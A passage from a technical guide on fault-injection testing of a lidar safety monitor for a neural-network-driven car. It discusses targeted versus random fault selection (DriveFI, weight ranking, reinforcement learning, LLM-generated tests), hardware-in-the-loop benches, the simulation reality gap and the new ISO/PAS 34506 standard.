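Before the campaign starts, the team should therefore divide the runs into groups by the time left for detection, and then report the number of runs and passes in each group. Runs in which immediate braking would also end in a collision belong in a group of their own, with the impact speeds. The team should give an overall figure only if driving data show how often each group occurs among real demands:

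overall monitor coverage = sum over all groups of (share of real demands × pass rate in the group)

If 60% of demands resembled the 40-metre case, 30% the 25-metre case and 10% the 15-metre case, the faster monitor would prevent the harm in 90% of demands and the slower one in 60%. These figures would no longer depend on how many runs the tester chose for each group.

The maneuver matters as well as the distance. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests in which a driving computer lost a fixed share of its camera frames. With 10% of the frames missing, the car completed 94% of its runs when following another vehicle, but only 55% when overtaking. With 1% missing, it completed almost 100% and 97%, respectively. A tester who had tried only car-following would have concluded that the system tolerates lost frames well.

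### Triggers taken from the traffic situation

If a fault's effect depends on the driving scene, testers can inject the fault when a particular scene occurs. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh tested this idea on openpilot, a driver-assistance program that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. They began with a hazard analysis to identify the situations in which a control action becomes unsafe. For instance, accelerating is dangerous when the car is closing in on a vehicle less than about two to three seconds ahead. They used such situations to trigger faults in the camera, radar and vehicle sensor data, and compared the results with those from injecting the same faults at random times.

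| | Situation triggers | Random times |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Runs in which the fault became active | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards with an alert to the driver | 914 (69%) | 757 (46%) |

Situation triggers produced a hazard in 23% of all runs, compared with 29% for random timing. Rubaiyat and colleagues nevertheless conclude that situation triggers work better, because 35.8% of the faults that became active led to a hazard, against 29.0% with random timing. That comparison leaves out the third of triggered runs in which the chosen situation never arose and the fault stayed inactive. It therefore ignores the time spent on those runs, at about four and a half minutes each.

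The last row matters more for testing a monitor. The software and the types of fault were the same, yet the share of hazards with an alert was 69% in the triggered campaign and 46% in the random one. The difference was largest when the car ahead braked to a stop, where the shares were 65% and 25%. Timing may not be the only reason, because the triggered faults ended when the situation did, while the random faults continued to the end of the run. A comparison of triggers needs to keep the fault duration fixed.

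### How DriveFI selects faults

Hand-written triggers require someone to think of the dangerous situations in advance. DriveFI, the tool that Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) present in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculates them from recorded simulations. Its measure of safety is the safety potential, δ:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel before it hits something, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with the strongest comfortable braking. The tool calculates both distances along the road and sideways, and treats the lane boundary as an obstacle so that leaving the lane counts as unsafe. The car is safe while δ is positive in both directions.

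Braking comfortably at 5 m/s², the example car needs 19.3 metres to stop. With the van 25 metres ahead, δ is 5.7 metres. DriveFI works in steps of 0.13 seconds, and one step without braking reduces δ to 3.9 metres, so the car is still safe if it loses the van for a single step. With the van 20 metres ahead, the same loss reduces δ from 0.7 to −1.1 metres. DriveFI looks for faults like the second one, which turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

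The tool uses a Bayesian network to predict a fault's effect without simulating it. A Bayesian network is a probability model drawn as a diagram, with arrows showing which variables influence which others. Here the arrows follow the structure of the driving software, from the perceived surroundings to the planned commands, the final throttle, brake and steering values, and the car's motion. Three copies of the diagram, linked in sequence, represent three successive moments. Each variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables pointing to it. The researchers estimated the weights from simulations with and without random faults.

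The selection then proceeds in four steps for each moment of a fault-free reference run:

1. Set one variable to its faulty value, such as full throttle, and cut the arrows leading into it. The normal causes no longer determine it.
2. Keep every variable that the fault cannot affect at its value from the reference run.
3. Calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next moment, and from these the new stopping distance.
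4. Select the fault if δ was positive in the reference run and the predicted δ is zero or less.

This is a counterfactual query about what would have happened at that moment if one value had been different. It differs from looking up what usually happens at full throttle, because drivers and driving software normally use full throttle when the road is clear.

The DriveFI study used 41 types of fault, such as setting the brake command to its maximum or removing an obstacle from the perceived scene. Each could occur at any of 2,400 moments in a driving scenario, which makes 98,400 possible faults per scenario. At nine minutes per simulation, testing every fault in one scenario would take 615 days. DriveFI selected 561 faults across three city scenarios in less than four hours. The driving system in these scenarios was Apollo, an open-source system from Baidu.

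"Safety-critical" was only a prediction at that stage. The researchers then simulated the 561 faults, which took another 54 hours, and 460 of them (82%) produced a hazard. They counted a hazard when the car came within one metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or moved more than 0.80 metres from the centre of its lane. The paper describes 95% of the hazards as accidents involving a pedestrian. But the median closest distance in these runs was 0.32 metres, so the count probably includes near misses as well as collisions.

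All the hazards came from 68 moments out of 7,200, and one of the three scenarios had none. Most of these moments were when the software first registered a pedestrian or began to brake, and some were in curves. Even without the Bayesian network, a tester of the lidar monitor can usefully start by deleting the obstacle just after it first appears in the object list, and again just as braking starts.

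The contrast with random injection is less clear-cut than 561 against none. About 5,000 random experiments over several weeks produced no hazard, but 2,400 of these were bit flips in the graphics processor of a different driving system, made by Nvidia. Only 1.9% of those bit flips changed a driving command. Faults had little effect because new sensor data arrived within a fraction of a second, the software combined several sensors, and a controller smoothed out sudden changes. DriveFI instead set variables in Apollo's software to extreme values. If the 460 confirmed faults were the only dangerous ones among the 295,200 on the three lists, random draws from those lists would find one about every 640 runs, or four days of simulation. DriveFI was still much faster, finding 460 in 58 hours.

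The published 3,690-fold speed-up compares four hours of selection with 615 days for one scenario. Including all three scenarios and the 54 hours of confirmation reduces the speed-up to about 760-fold. Neither figure appears to include the simulations that supplied the training data.

Longer faults could cause hazards without such careful timing. Jha and colleagues also held some outputs at a wrong value for 10 to 100 steps, or roughly 1.3 to 13 seconds. Apollo could often compensate for excess throttle by braking afterwards, but in one run a four-second fault came too late for the car to stop. A test plan that injects only single-step faults would miss this weakness unless a fault happened to occur at the right moment.

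### Selecting weights inside the network

DriveFI changes the outputs of software modules. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues searched for critical locations inside the neural networks. They studied Learning by Cheating (LBC), a research system that steers a simulated car without a human driver, and a newer version of openpilot. LBC's network has 21 million weights, so there are about 21 billion ways to flip two bits in a single weight somewhere in the network.

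They ranked the weights with a Taylor criterion, which estimates how much each weight contributes to the network's accuracy:

importance = (gradient × weight)²

The gradient shows how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in a weight. One pass over recorded driving data is enough to rank millions of weights this way. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, so a weight near zero gets a low rank even if flipping a bit in its exponent would be disastrous. The ranking can therefore identify critical weights, but a low rank does not show that a weight is harmless.

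The researchers flipped two bits in one weight before each drive and left the error in place throughout. All the runs in the main comparison used the same curved road in cloudy weather.

| Weights selected | LBC: runs with an accident | Openpilot: runs with a hazard | Openpilot: runs in which it returned control to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 5.9% | 2.6% | 21.4% |
| 500 most important | 12% | 10.8% | 21.0% |
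| 50 most important | 14% | 22.7% | 18.3% |

Neither system had any hazards without a fault. Selecting the 50 most important weights multiplied openpilot's hazard rate by almost nine, while its safety checks returned control to the driver slightly less often. Alerts that the planning software could not find a feasible path fell from 19.8% of runs to 4.0%. The most damaging faults apparently made the network produce wrong outputs that were plausible enough for the checks to accept. Accidents still occurred in no more than 0.5% of openpilot runs because the driver could take over. The example car has no attentive driver, so its lidar monitor would have to handle the remaining cases.

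Schmedding and colleagues tested Ranger on LBC. Ranger limits the values passed between a network's layers to the range observed in fault-free driving. It reduced the effects of faults on straight roads, in curves and at junctions, and in every type of weather they tested. In four faulty versions of the network that they examined more closely, Ranger reduced the accident rate from 100% to zero for faults in layers 10 and 30. The rate stayed at 100% for a fault in layer 37, near the output, and fell only from 85% to 78% for one in layer 38. Limiting a wrong value in an early layer prevents most of the damage because the value passes through many more calculations, but near the output, a value limited to the permitted range can still be a bad driving command.

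Four examples are too few to estimate how well Ranger works overall. They do show that a tester could report complete success or almost complete failure by choosing the layer, just as choosing the distance to the van determines the lidar monitor's score.

Two features of the study limit how far its percentages apply to a production car. First, it examined what happens when nothing reacts to a double bit flip. Common error-correcting memory detects such an error, though it cannot repair it, so a car could stop relying on the network immediately. Second, the study chose where to inject each fault but not when, because the error was present from the start. A test for the lidar monitor could choose both by corrupting an important weight when the van is 40 metres away, and again at 25 metres.

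### Reinforcement learning, language models and formal methods

Researchers have also tried letting a program learn which faults to inject. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for good results and adjusts its choices. *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-Based Fault Injection* (Moradi, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) applies this to settings such as a fault's timing and size. In two case studies on simulation models, the learning program found more faults, and more severe ones, than random injection did. *DELFASE* (Sedaghatbaf, Moradi and colleagues, 2022) proposes deep learning for the same search.

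The reward determines what such a program looks for. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, a research plan without experiments, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) suggest rewarding it for each gain in diagnostic coverage, relative to the resources the injection uses. If coverage means the share of injected faults that the safety mechanism detects, this reward could lead the program to choose faults that are easy to detect. To search for weaknesses, the program should be rewarded for finding faults that the mechanism misses.

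Yuan and Kurdahi used a large language model to write the tests. The model takes a driving scenario and a description of the fault, including its type, trigger and severity, and produces a version of the scenario that includes the fault. They refined the model's answers on 600 combinations of scenario and fault, trained it on the results and tested it on another 200. For a driving system with separate perception and planning, 96% of the generated programs compiled, and 93% of those ran successfully. With a model that lacked this training, 68% compiled. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the method cuts preparation time by a factor of 72.

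Their results also show why the generated tests need checking against the original ones. With 10% of camera frames missing, the car completed 62% of the generated overtaking runs but only 55% of those that engineers had prepared by hand, so the generated tests were somewhat too easy in the most demanding scenario. During training, the researchers also returned to the model any test whose fault had no relevant effect, and the model could then change the trigger time or make the fault more severe. This produces informative tests, but it removes the harmless cases needed to estimate the failure rate.

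In principle, formal methods can rule out whole groups of faults by mathematical proof, but they have had little success in driving so far. *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* describes two attempts, both using a simulation of one car following another along 750 metres of road. The first translated the vehicle models into logical formulas so that a solver could search for fault settings that would break a safety requirement. The second tried to learn a simplified model of the simulation automatically. In both cases the number of possible states grew too large, and the learning often never finished.

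They also suggest a more modest combination, which is to find the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions first and then inject faults close to it. For the example car, the time-budget formula already gives this boundary. A monitor that sends its command after 0.5 seconds can only just prevent a collision with a stopped van if the network loses the van at 23.2 metres. Runs at 22, 23 and 24 metres will show whether the real monitor matches the calculation, and are more informative than a hundred runs at 40 metres.

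### Separate campaigns for search and sampling

A targeted search finds weaknesses quickly because it avoids the cases in which nothing happens. For the same reason, its success rate doesn't estimate how likely a failure is. In DriveFI, 460 of the selected faults (82%) caused a hazard, but those 460 made up only 0.16% of the full list. The 0.16% isn't the probability of a hazard on the road either, because the list counts every fault at every moment once, however rare it is in reality.

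Weighting each run can sometimes correct for a biased selection. The weight is how often the case occurs in reality divided by how often the search would choose it. This fails if the search never chooses some cases. DriveFI never selected 56% of its fault types, so weighting its runs can't provide information about those faults. A team should therefore plan two campaigns.

**The search campaign** looks for defects, so for a monitor it should look for runs in which the monitor fails although immediate braking would have prevented the collision. Without the braking condition, a program rewarded for collisions would soon move every injection to 15 metres, where braking cannot help. In the example, the search could vary the distance, the rain, the delay of the lidar data and the duration of the fault. The team then explains each failure, corrects the monitor and keeps the run as a permanent test.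 A pass rate calculated from these runs would not be meaningful.

The sampling campaign measures the safety monitor's performance. Before it starts, the team lists the possible faults, scenes, start times and durations, and gives each a probability of being drawn. These probabilities can come from failure rates for hardware faults and from recorded drives for the network's own errors. The team then draws the runs at random using these probabilities and keeps every run, including those in which nothing happened.

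Purely random draws would waste most runs on harmless moments. To avoid this without biasing the result, the team can group the cases by detection time, run a fixed number of randomly drawn cases from each group, and weight each group's results by how often the group occurs on the road. The number of runs depends on the precision required for the safety argument.

The search should come first, so that the sampling campaign measures the corrected monitor. The two should also use different scenes, because developers may have tuned the monitor to the scenes where the search found failures. If sampling reveals another defect and the developers correct it, the measured rate applies only to the old version, and the team has to draw a new sample.

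## Running the tests on a hardware-in-the-loop bench

A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) bench connects a real control computer to a simulated car. The simulator supplies the sensor signals, the computer calculates commands, and the simulator moves the car accordingly. The simulator has to run in real time because the control computer keeps running whether or not the next sensor value is ready. A tester can put the lidar monitor's computer on such a bench and drive the example car at the same stopped van a hundred times a day without damaging anything.

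Hardware-in-the-loop testing is routine for ordinary control units. A car driven by a neural network that uses camera input requires far more from the simulator, and several assumptions no longer hold that bench engineers rarely have to question.

### A conventional bench

*Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026) describes a typical bench, built with equipment from the company dSPACE. One device simulates a petrol engine, the rest of the vehicle, the driver and the surroundings. Another emulates the engine's control unit. The two devices exchange sensor readings and commands over a CAN bus, the data line that links control units in most cars. A PC stores the results.

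The bench injects a fault by altering a signal on its way to the control unit, whose software stays unchanged. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) defines eight kinds of sensor fault, each with a simple formula. In the table, h(t) is the correct signal at time t and f(t) is the signal the control unit receives. The examples apply the formulas to the example car's wheel speed at 50 km/h.

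| Fault | f(t) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | g · h(t) | With g = 0.9, the reading is 45 km/h |
| Offset | h(t) + b | The reading is always 5 km/h too low |
| Stuck-at | b | The reading stays at 50 km/h after the car has stopped |
| Delay | h(t − τ) | During braking at 8 m/s², a half-second delay makes the reading 14 km/h too high |
| Noise | h(t) + n(t) | The reading jumps about around the true speed |
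| Packet loss | h(t) with probability p, otherwise 0 or undefined | Some readings never arrive |
| Drift | h(t) + d(t) | The error grows by 1 km/h every minute |
| Spike | h(t) + s(t) | A single reading of 200 km/h |

The packet-loss formula gives the value of a lost message as "0 or undefined", so the result depends on how the receiving software handles the loss. If it sets the speed to zero, the lidar monitor calculates that no braking is required and does nothing. If it keeps the last valid speed, losing one message has almost no effect.

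Abboush and colleagues compare each faulty run with a fault-free recording, called the golden run. In one test they delayed the signal from the accelerator pedal. The system tolerated the delay for the first 120 seconds, but between 175 and 375 seconds the engine speed deviated enough to violate a safety requirement. They also used language models to choose which sensor to disturb, based on written safety requirements. The best model scored 97.5% on a combined measure of wrong and missed choices, but engineers still had to decide when to inject the fault.

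The bench can check many requirements automatically. For example, Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch describe a requirement that engine speed may exceed the demanded value by more than 10% for at most 500 milliseconds. A similar rule for the lidar monitor requires braking to take effect within 0.93 seconds when the network stops detecting the van at 25 metres. Checking either rule would require logs with finer timing than the recordings used for fault diagnosis in the 2026 study, which contain one sample every half second.

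Only recordings that violated a requirement went to a language model for diagnosis, and the best models were right in 81.6% of cases. This can save engineers time when they have thousands of recordings, but they would still have to check the model's explanation before changing any code.

All of this also applies to the lidar monitor's ordinary inputs and outputs, such as wheel speed and brake commands. The camera and lidar data are harder to supply.

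### The ADDT bench

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (*ADDT*, 2025) built the Autonomous Driving Digital Twin, a bench for camera-driven cars. A workstation runs CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and sends rendered camera images over Ethernet to an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. Yuan and Kurdahi, who used the same bench for FaultGene, report that it can handle six low-resolution or three higher-resolution camera streams at ten frames a second. The Jetson runs separate perception, planning and control programs and returns driving commands a hundred times a second.

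The bench injects sensor faults by delaying the time stamps on camera frames, and the perception program discards frames that arrive too late. The bench can also falsify the stored position and angle of a camera, or flip bits in the registers of the Jetson's processors. The table shows how often the car completed its task for each share of missing frames.

| Maneuver | 1% missing | 2% | 5% | 10% |
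|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The unrounded percentages are all consistent with 240 runs per entry. If that is the number of runs, the car failed 109 overtaking runs at the highest loss rate and 14 runs in which it followed another vehicle. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

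In the bit-flip tests, faults in the control program did the most harm, followed by faults in planning and then perception. Yuan and Kurdahi explain that control errors act directly on the steering, throttle and brakes. A perception error also has less time to do damage if the next camera frame replaces it. For the example car, this is a reason to connect the monitor's braking command downstream of the control program, where a fault in that program cannot block it.

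Neither study had a separate safety monitor on the bench, so the results measure the driving system and give no monitor coverage. The mission success rate would also need changing as a score, because adding a good monitor could lower it. If a monitor stops the car during a dangerous overtaking maneuver, it may prevent a collision, but the car has not completed its task. A tester who wants to reuse these scenarios should select the failed runs that ended in a collision and repeat them with the monitor on.

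Time on the bench also limits how much automation can shorten a campaign. Yuan and Kurdahi allow two minutes to set up each run and ten to execute it, so 1,000 runs take 200 hours. Preparing 20 fault types by hand takes another 240 hours, which FaultGene reduces to just over three. This makes preparation 72 times faster, but the whole campaign only about twice as fast. With 100 runs, the campaign would be 11 times faster, because preparation would make up most of the original time.

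### Rendered images and real ones

A conventional bench can send a control unit almost exactly the voltage or message it would receive in a car. But a camera network on a bench receives rendered images, and it may miss a van that it would detect on the road, or detect one that it would miss there. Researchers call such differences between simulated and real tests the reality gap. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a simulation that is easier than reality gives engineers false confidence, while one that causes failures of its own sends them looking for defects the car doesn't have.

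*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco et al., 2021) describes itself as the first work to quantify the gap between simulation and reality for driving systems. It compared a small physical car with its simulated twin and found measurable differences in how the whole system behaved. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) looked for the causes by driving a small car around indoor tracks with obstacles. Some runs used a camera network trained on real images. Others used a lidar-based system that found obstacles by grouping nearby points, without any learned parts, much as the example monitor might.

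The same scenarios were run in four setups. In pure simulation, both the car and its sensors were virtual. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software inserted virtual objects into real sensor data. The last setup used the real car, sensors and obstacles. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

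| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

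With the same camera network, simulation produced false failures in one scenario and missed real failures in another, so a single correction factor could not fix both. Feeding simulated camera images to a real car did not help either, since the network failed in all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs. A HIL bench uses a real computer instead of a real car, but its images also come from a simulator.

The lidar result matters more for the example monitor. The lidar system had no learned parts, yet all of its failures occurred in the real runs and none in simulation. When the researchers gave the planning software the true obstacle positions, it passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the failures came from perception. The sample is small, and if the real and simulated failure rates were the same, all four failures would still fall among the real runs about 4% of the time. The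 car was also tiny and slow, with a depth sensor that reached only five metres. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that simulated lidar is accurate just because the algorithm behind it is simple.

A team can look for this problem by recording real scenes, rebuilding them in the simulator and running the same perception software on both. It should compare the results scene by scene, because the totals can match even when the errors differ. Suppose the network misses 50 of 1,000 vans in the real images and 50 in the rendered ones, but only ten vans are missed in both. The miss rates are equal, but 40 of the real misses don't occur on the bench. Comparing results on fixed images is also not enough. *Mind the Gap!* cites work by Haq and colleagues in which tests on fixed images gave more favourable results than simulated driving, because small errors built up as the car moved.

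For the lidar monitor, the tester can avoid part of the problem by deleting the van from the object list, so that the demand on the monitor no longer depends on how the network responds to a rendered image. The monitor's lidar data still has to be realistic, so the bench should replay real scans where possible, or insert a virtual van into them. Lambertenghi and colleagues combined real and virtual depth data by keeping the nearer distance at each pixel. This retains the real background and its noise, but the inserted van is still idealised.

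An out-of-distribution detector is the hardest monitor to test on the bench. If developers trained it on real road images, it may flag every rendered image as unfamiliar and so appear to catch every fault. They can detect this problem by checking its alarm rate in fault-free runs.

### One scene model behind both sensors

On the bench, the camera and the lidar both receive input from the same virtual scene. The simulator has the van's exact position and can give both sensors a perfectly timed and aligned view of it. Real sensors scan at slightly different moments, have different mounting errors and get dirty separately, so they disagree more often.

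The simulator can also make the sensors' failures too independent, for instance if its rain affects only the camera. Suppose that in 1,000 real scenes with a van, the network misses the van in 50, the lidar misses it in 20, and both miss it in 10. A bench might reproduce the 50 and the 20 but have only one scene in which both fail. The monitor would then catch 98% of the network's misses on the bench and 80% on the road, even though each simulated sensor had passed its own validation.

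Comparing the number of joint misses in real and simulated data exposes this error. To correct it, the team should fit each sensor's simulated response to measurements taken in the same rain. One study reviewed by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues did part of this by calibrating simulated lidar and road spray against real measurements. Timing and mounting errors, by contrast, should vary separately for each sensor unless they have a shared cause in the car.

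Only 61 of the 235 studies in the review report measures from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those 61 do not establish which differences between simulation and reality change a test's result. A published realism score for a camera or lidar model is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will get the same test results on the road as on the bench.

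### When two identical runs differ

Comparing a faulty run with a reference run assumes that only the fault differs between them. An engine test with a fixed driving cycle comes close to meeting this assumption. The assumption holds less well when a person drives, as in some of the virtual test drives that Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch (2026) recorded on a similar bench for *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach*.

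With a camera network, runs of the same test can differ. If a rendered image arrives slightly late in one run, the network may begin to brake one frame later. At 50 km/h the car is then 1.4 metres further along the road, which changes the next image and the next decision. In a software simulation, the tester can remove these timing differences by making the simulator and the driving program wait for each other, but a real control computer on a bench runs on its own clock and does not wait for the simulator.

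A tester who runs the reference test twice will notice the variation between runs, because the recordings won't match. The more serious error is to mistake this variation for an effect of the monitor. The lidar system failed in four of eight real runs, which shows how much the outcome of one scenario can vary. Suppose a fault leads to a collision in half of all runs and the monitor never does anything. If the tester runs the scene once with the monitor off and once with it on, there is a one-in-four chance that only the first run will end in a collision, and the tester would then wrongly credit the monitor with preventing one in the second.

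Instead of comparing signals point by point, the tester should:

- repeat the reference run, perhaps 20 times, and use the spread as the normal range;
- discard a faulty run if it was already outside that range before the injection;
- trigger the fault at a fixed distance from the van, since a trigger at a fixed time could be off by 1.4 metres or more;
- count a collision as prevented only if the log shows that the monitor sent a braking command early enough.

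Repeated runs with the monitor off and on give two collision rates to compare. Replaying recorded runs with the monitor on avoids variation between runs, but the recorded car cannot respond when the monitor brakes.

### Injection tools that slow the computer

A fault injector can disturb the system under test. This is rarely a problem on the conventional bench, because the simulator alters the signal before sending it and the control unit does no extra work. Yu and colleagues flipped bits inside the Jetson with tools that insert extra instructions into the programs running on its processors. Those instructions take time, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Yuan and Kurdahi report how much. Yuan and Kurdahi do name timing as a limitation of FaultGene, which does not yet consider it when generating tests.

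Suppose the camera network normally takes 80 of the 100 milliseconds available for each frame, and the injector adds 30. Every result is now late, so a timing monitor raises the alarm. The test report will list the bit flip as detected, even though the monitor was reacting to the injector's delay. Without that delay, the same bit flip might have gone unnoticed.

To check whether the fault injection tool itself affects the results, testers can run a dummy injection, in which the tool goes through all its steps but writes back the original value. If processing times or alarms differ from those in a run without the tool, the tool is too intrusive for timing tests. In that case, the reference run should include the dummy injection so that it has the same delay as the run with the fault. The same applies to a device that intercepts lidar scans to alter or freeze them, because decoding and resending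 a scan takes much longer than changing one number on a CAN bus.

Including the tool in both runs makes them comparable, but it does not restore the original timing. If the monitor passes despite the added delay, the result is conservative. If it fails by a few milliseconds, the tester needs to repeat the run with a less intrusive method, such as placing the faulty value in memory before the program starts.

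### The bench computer and the production chip

None of these studies clearly ran its bench tests on the computer that would go into a car. The 2026 study of sensor faults emulated its engine controller, ADDT used a Jetson, and Lambertenghi and colleagues ran all the driving software on a workstation, even when the real car was moving.

For a rule-based monitor, a different chip mostly changes the timing. If the van is lost at 25 metres, the lidar monitor has 130 milliseconds to process the fifth scan after the loss, and the worst case from Bansal and colleagues is 48 milliseconds. A production chip could take more than twice as long and still process that scan in time. If it took three times as long, it would miss the deadline, and it might also fall behind the incoming scans, which arrive every 100 milliseconds.

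The load can also depend on the scene, since the perception software has more objects to process on a crowded street than on a road with a single van. Timing tests should therefore include the busiest junction the car may encounter. If the production chip slows down to avoid overheating, the tests should also cover the chip at its highest permitted temperature.

Bit-flip results from a development board transfer less well to the production computer. The production chip may have memory that corrects single-bit errors, so flips that disrupt the development board would do nothing in the car. It may also store the network's weights in another number format. The team can check for differences by sending the same recorded inputs to both computers and comparing their outputs and processing times. Early tests on a development board are still useful for finding design mistakes, but coverage figures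 should come from runs on the production chip with the final software.

### The car at its limits

Engineers usually tune a vehicle model to measurements from ordinary driving. Fault injection then takes the simulated car into states where nobody checked the model, such as emergency braking in a curve or steering that jumps to one side. Suppose a fault at 50 km/h turns the wheels enough for a radius of ten metres. That turn would require a sideways acceleration of 19 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. A simple model may let the car follow the curve anyway, although a real car would slide straight on.

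The small-car experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues show that a simulation model can be more accurate in one condition than in another. The simulated car turned with a radius of 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The researchers suspect that the developers tuned the model using right turns only.

The simulated car's brakes were apparently only half as strong as the real car's, even though the two cars stopped in similar distances. The real car stopped in 0.18 metres on average and the simulated one in 0.16, but the simulated car was travelling at 0.29 m/s instead of 0.43. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so with equally strong brakes the simulated car should have stopped in about 0.08 metres.

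A much smaller error can change the test result for the example car. If the bench uses a deceleration of 8 m/s² and the simulated car stops one metre short of the van, a real car that brakes at only 7 m/s² would hit the van at about 11 km/h. The tester should therefore record the highest braking and sideways acceleration in each run and compare them with the range over which the team has validated the model. Runs outside that range can still show that the monitor sent its command in time, but a track test is needed to determine whether the car would have avoided the collision.

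### A standard for virtual test environments

On October 7, 2026, ISO published the first internationally agreed method for judging whether a simulator is good enough for this kind of evidence, ISO/PAS 34506, *Qualification of virtual test environments* (ISO, 2026). According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the specification provides for qualification at three levels: how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how people use it.

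For the lidar monitor's bench, the first level could mean comparing simulated braking runs with track runs. Evidence about development could include who changed the scene models and how they tested each change. For usage, the team might have to show that it draws conclusions only about speeds, weather and maneuvers that the comparison covered. These are examples, and a team that wants to comply needs the detailed criteria in the document.

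The standard builds on work by the two people who led it, Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada and Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick. In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, they and their colleagues proposed a qualification procedure based on the test's objective and the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, and checked the approach against track tests in Canada. ISO (2022) also included an informative annex on qualifying virtual test platforms in ISO 34502, an earlier standard on scenario-based safety evaluation.

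UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, both recently adopted, require safety evidence from a combination of virtual, track and road tests, and proof that the test environments are credible. Highways News reports that carmakers can use the new ISO/PAS 34506 to support that proof for type approval under the UN regulation, but that it does not replace the regulation's own requirements.

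Its scope excludes much of what a monitor test depends on. It covers the environment as a whole, with or without feedback from the car's actions, but not the validation of individual sensor or vehicle dynamics models. It also does not evaluate the driving system. A bench could therefore qualify, and its users would still have to show that the simulated lidar responds properly to rain and that the brake model stays accurate when braking at 8 m/s².

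It is unclear how the standard treats HIL benches. According to the scope of a draft that ISO (2026) listed in March, the method could extend to hardware-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop testing, but the published scope mentions neither. A team that plans to rely on a HIL bench should check the full text and ask the approval authority before spending months collecting results.

### Choosing the test level

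The cheapest adequate test level depends on what determines the outcome. Software simulation is enough for outcomes that follow from geometry and program logic, and a team can run thousands of simulated tests in parallel. A HIL bench is slower, but worth using when real timing, memory or communication matters. Only a test vehicle can show how real sensors, tyres and brakes behave. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the hardware for their bench costs less than $5,000, while a test vehicle costs more than $50,000, plus maintenance and safety staff.

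| Fault class | Main test level | Where to confirm a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hardware fault in a processor or accelerator | Software simulation or emulation of the circuit | HIL bench, for the effect on driving |
| Transient bit flip | Software simulation, to find the critical bits | HIL bench with the production chip |
| Software fault that does not affect timing | Software simulation | HIL bench |
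| Late, overloaded or stopped program | HIL bench | Test vehicle |
| Communication fault | HIL bench | Test vehicle, for the braking command |
| Frozen, missing or delayed sensor data | HIL bench | Test vehicle |
| Misaligned sensor | Software simulation | Test vehicle, with the sensor physically turned |
| Rain, fog or glare | Test vehicle | None; use its data to calibrate the simulations |
| Missed, invented or misplaced object | Software simulation | HIL bench, for cases near the time limit |
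| Fault in the monitor's memory, settings or self-test | HIL bench | Test vehicle, for the warning and safe response |
| Fault in a shared clock, power supply or memory | HIL bench with production units | Test vehicle, for power faults |
| Fault in the training data or learning algorithm | Software simulation, by injecting the wrong outputs | HIL bench, for the monitor's response |
| Frequency and pattern of the network's own errors | Test vehicle in ordinary driving | None |

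The vehicle tests should come early enough to correct the simulations. In a few dozen braking runs towards a soft dummy van, with the dummy deleted from the network's object list, the team would measure the stopping distance and the time the brakes take to build up force. If that time were 0.4 seconds instead of the assumed 0.3, the car would need another 1.4 metres to stop. The team would then have to rescore every simulated run near the limit, and some that had passed would become collisions.

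## Turning test results into a coverage claim

After a test campaign, the team must turn a list of runs and outcomes into a coverage figure that an assessor can check. ISO 26262 prescribes most of the calculation for hardware faults. The same arithmetic works for a lidar monitor that guards a neural network, but the inputs are much harder to obtain.

### Failure rates and diagnostic coverage

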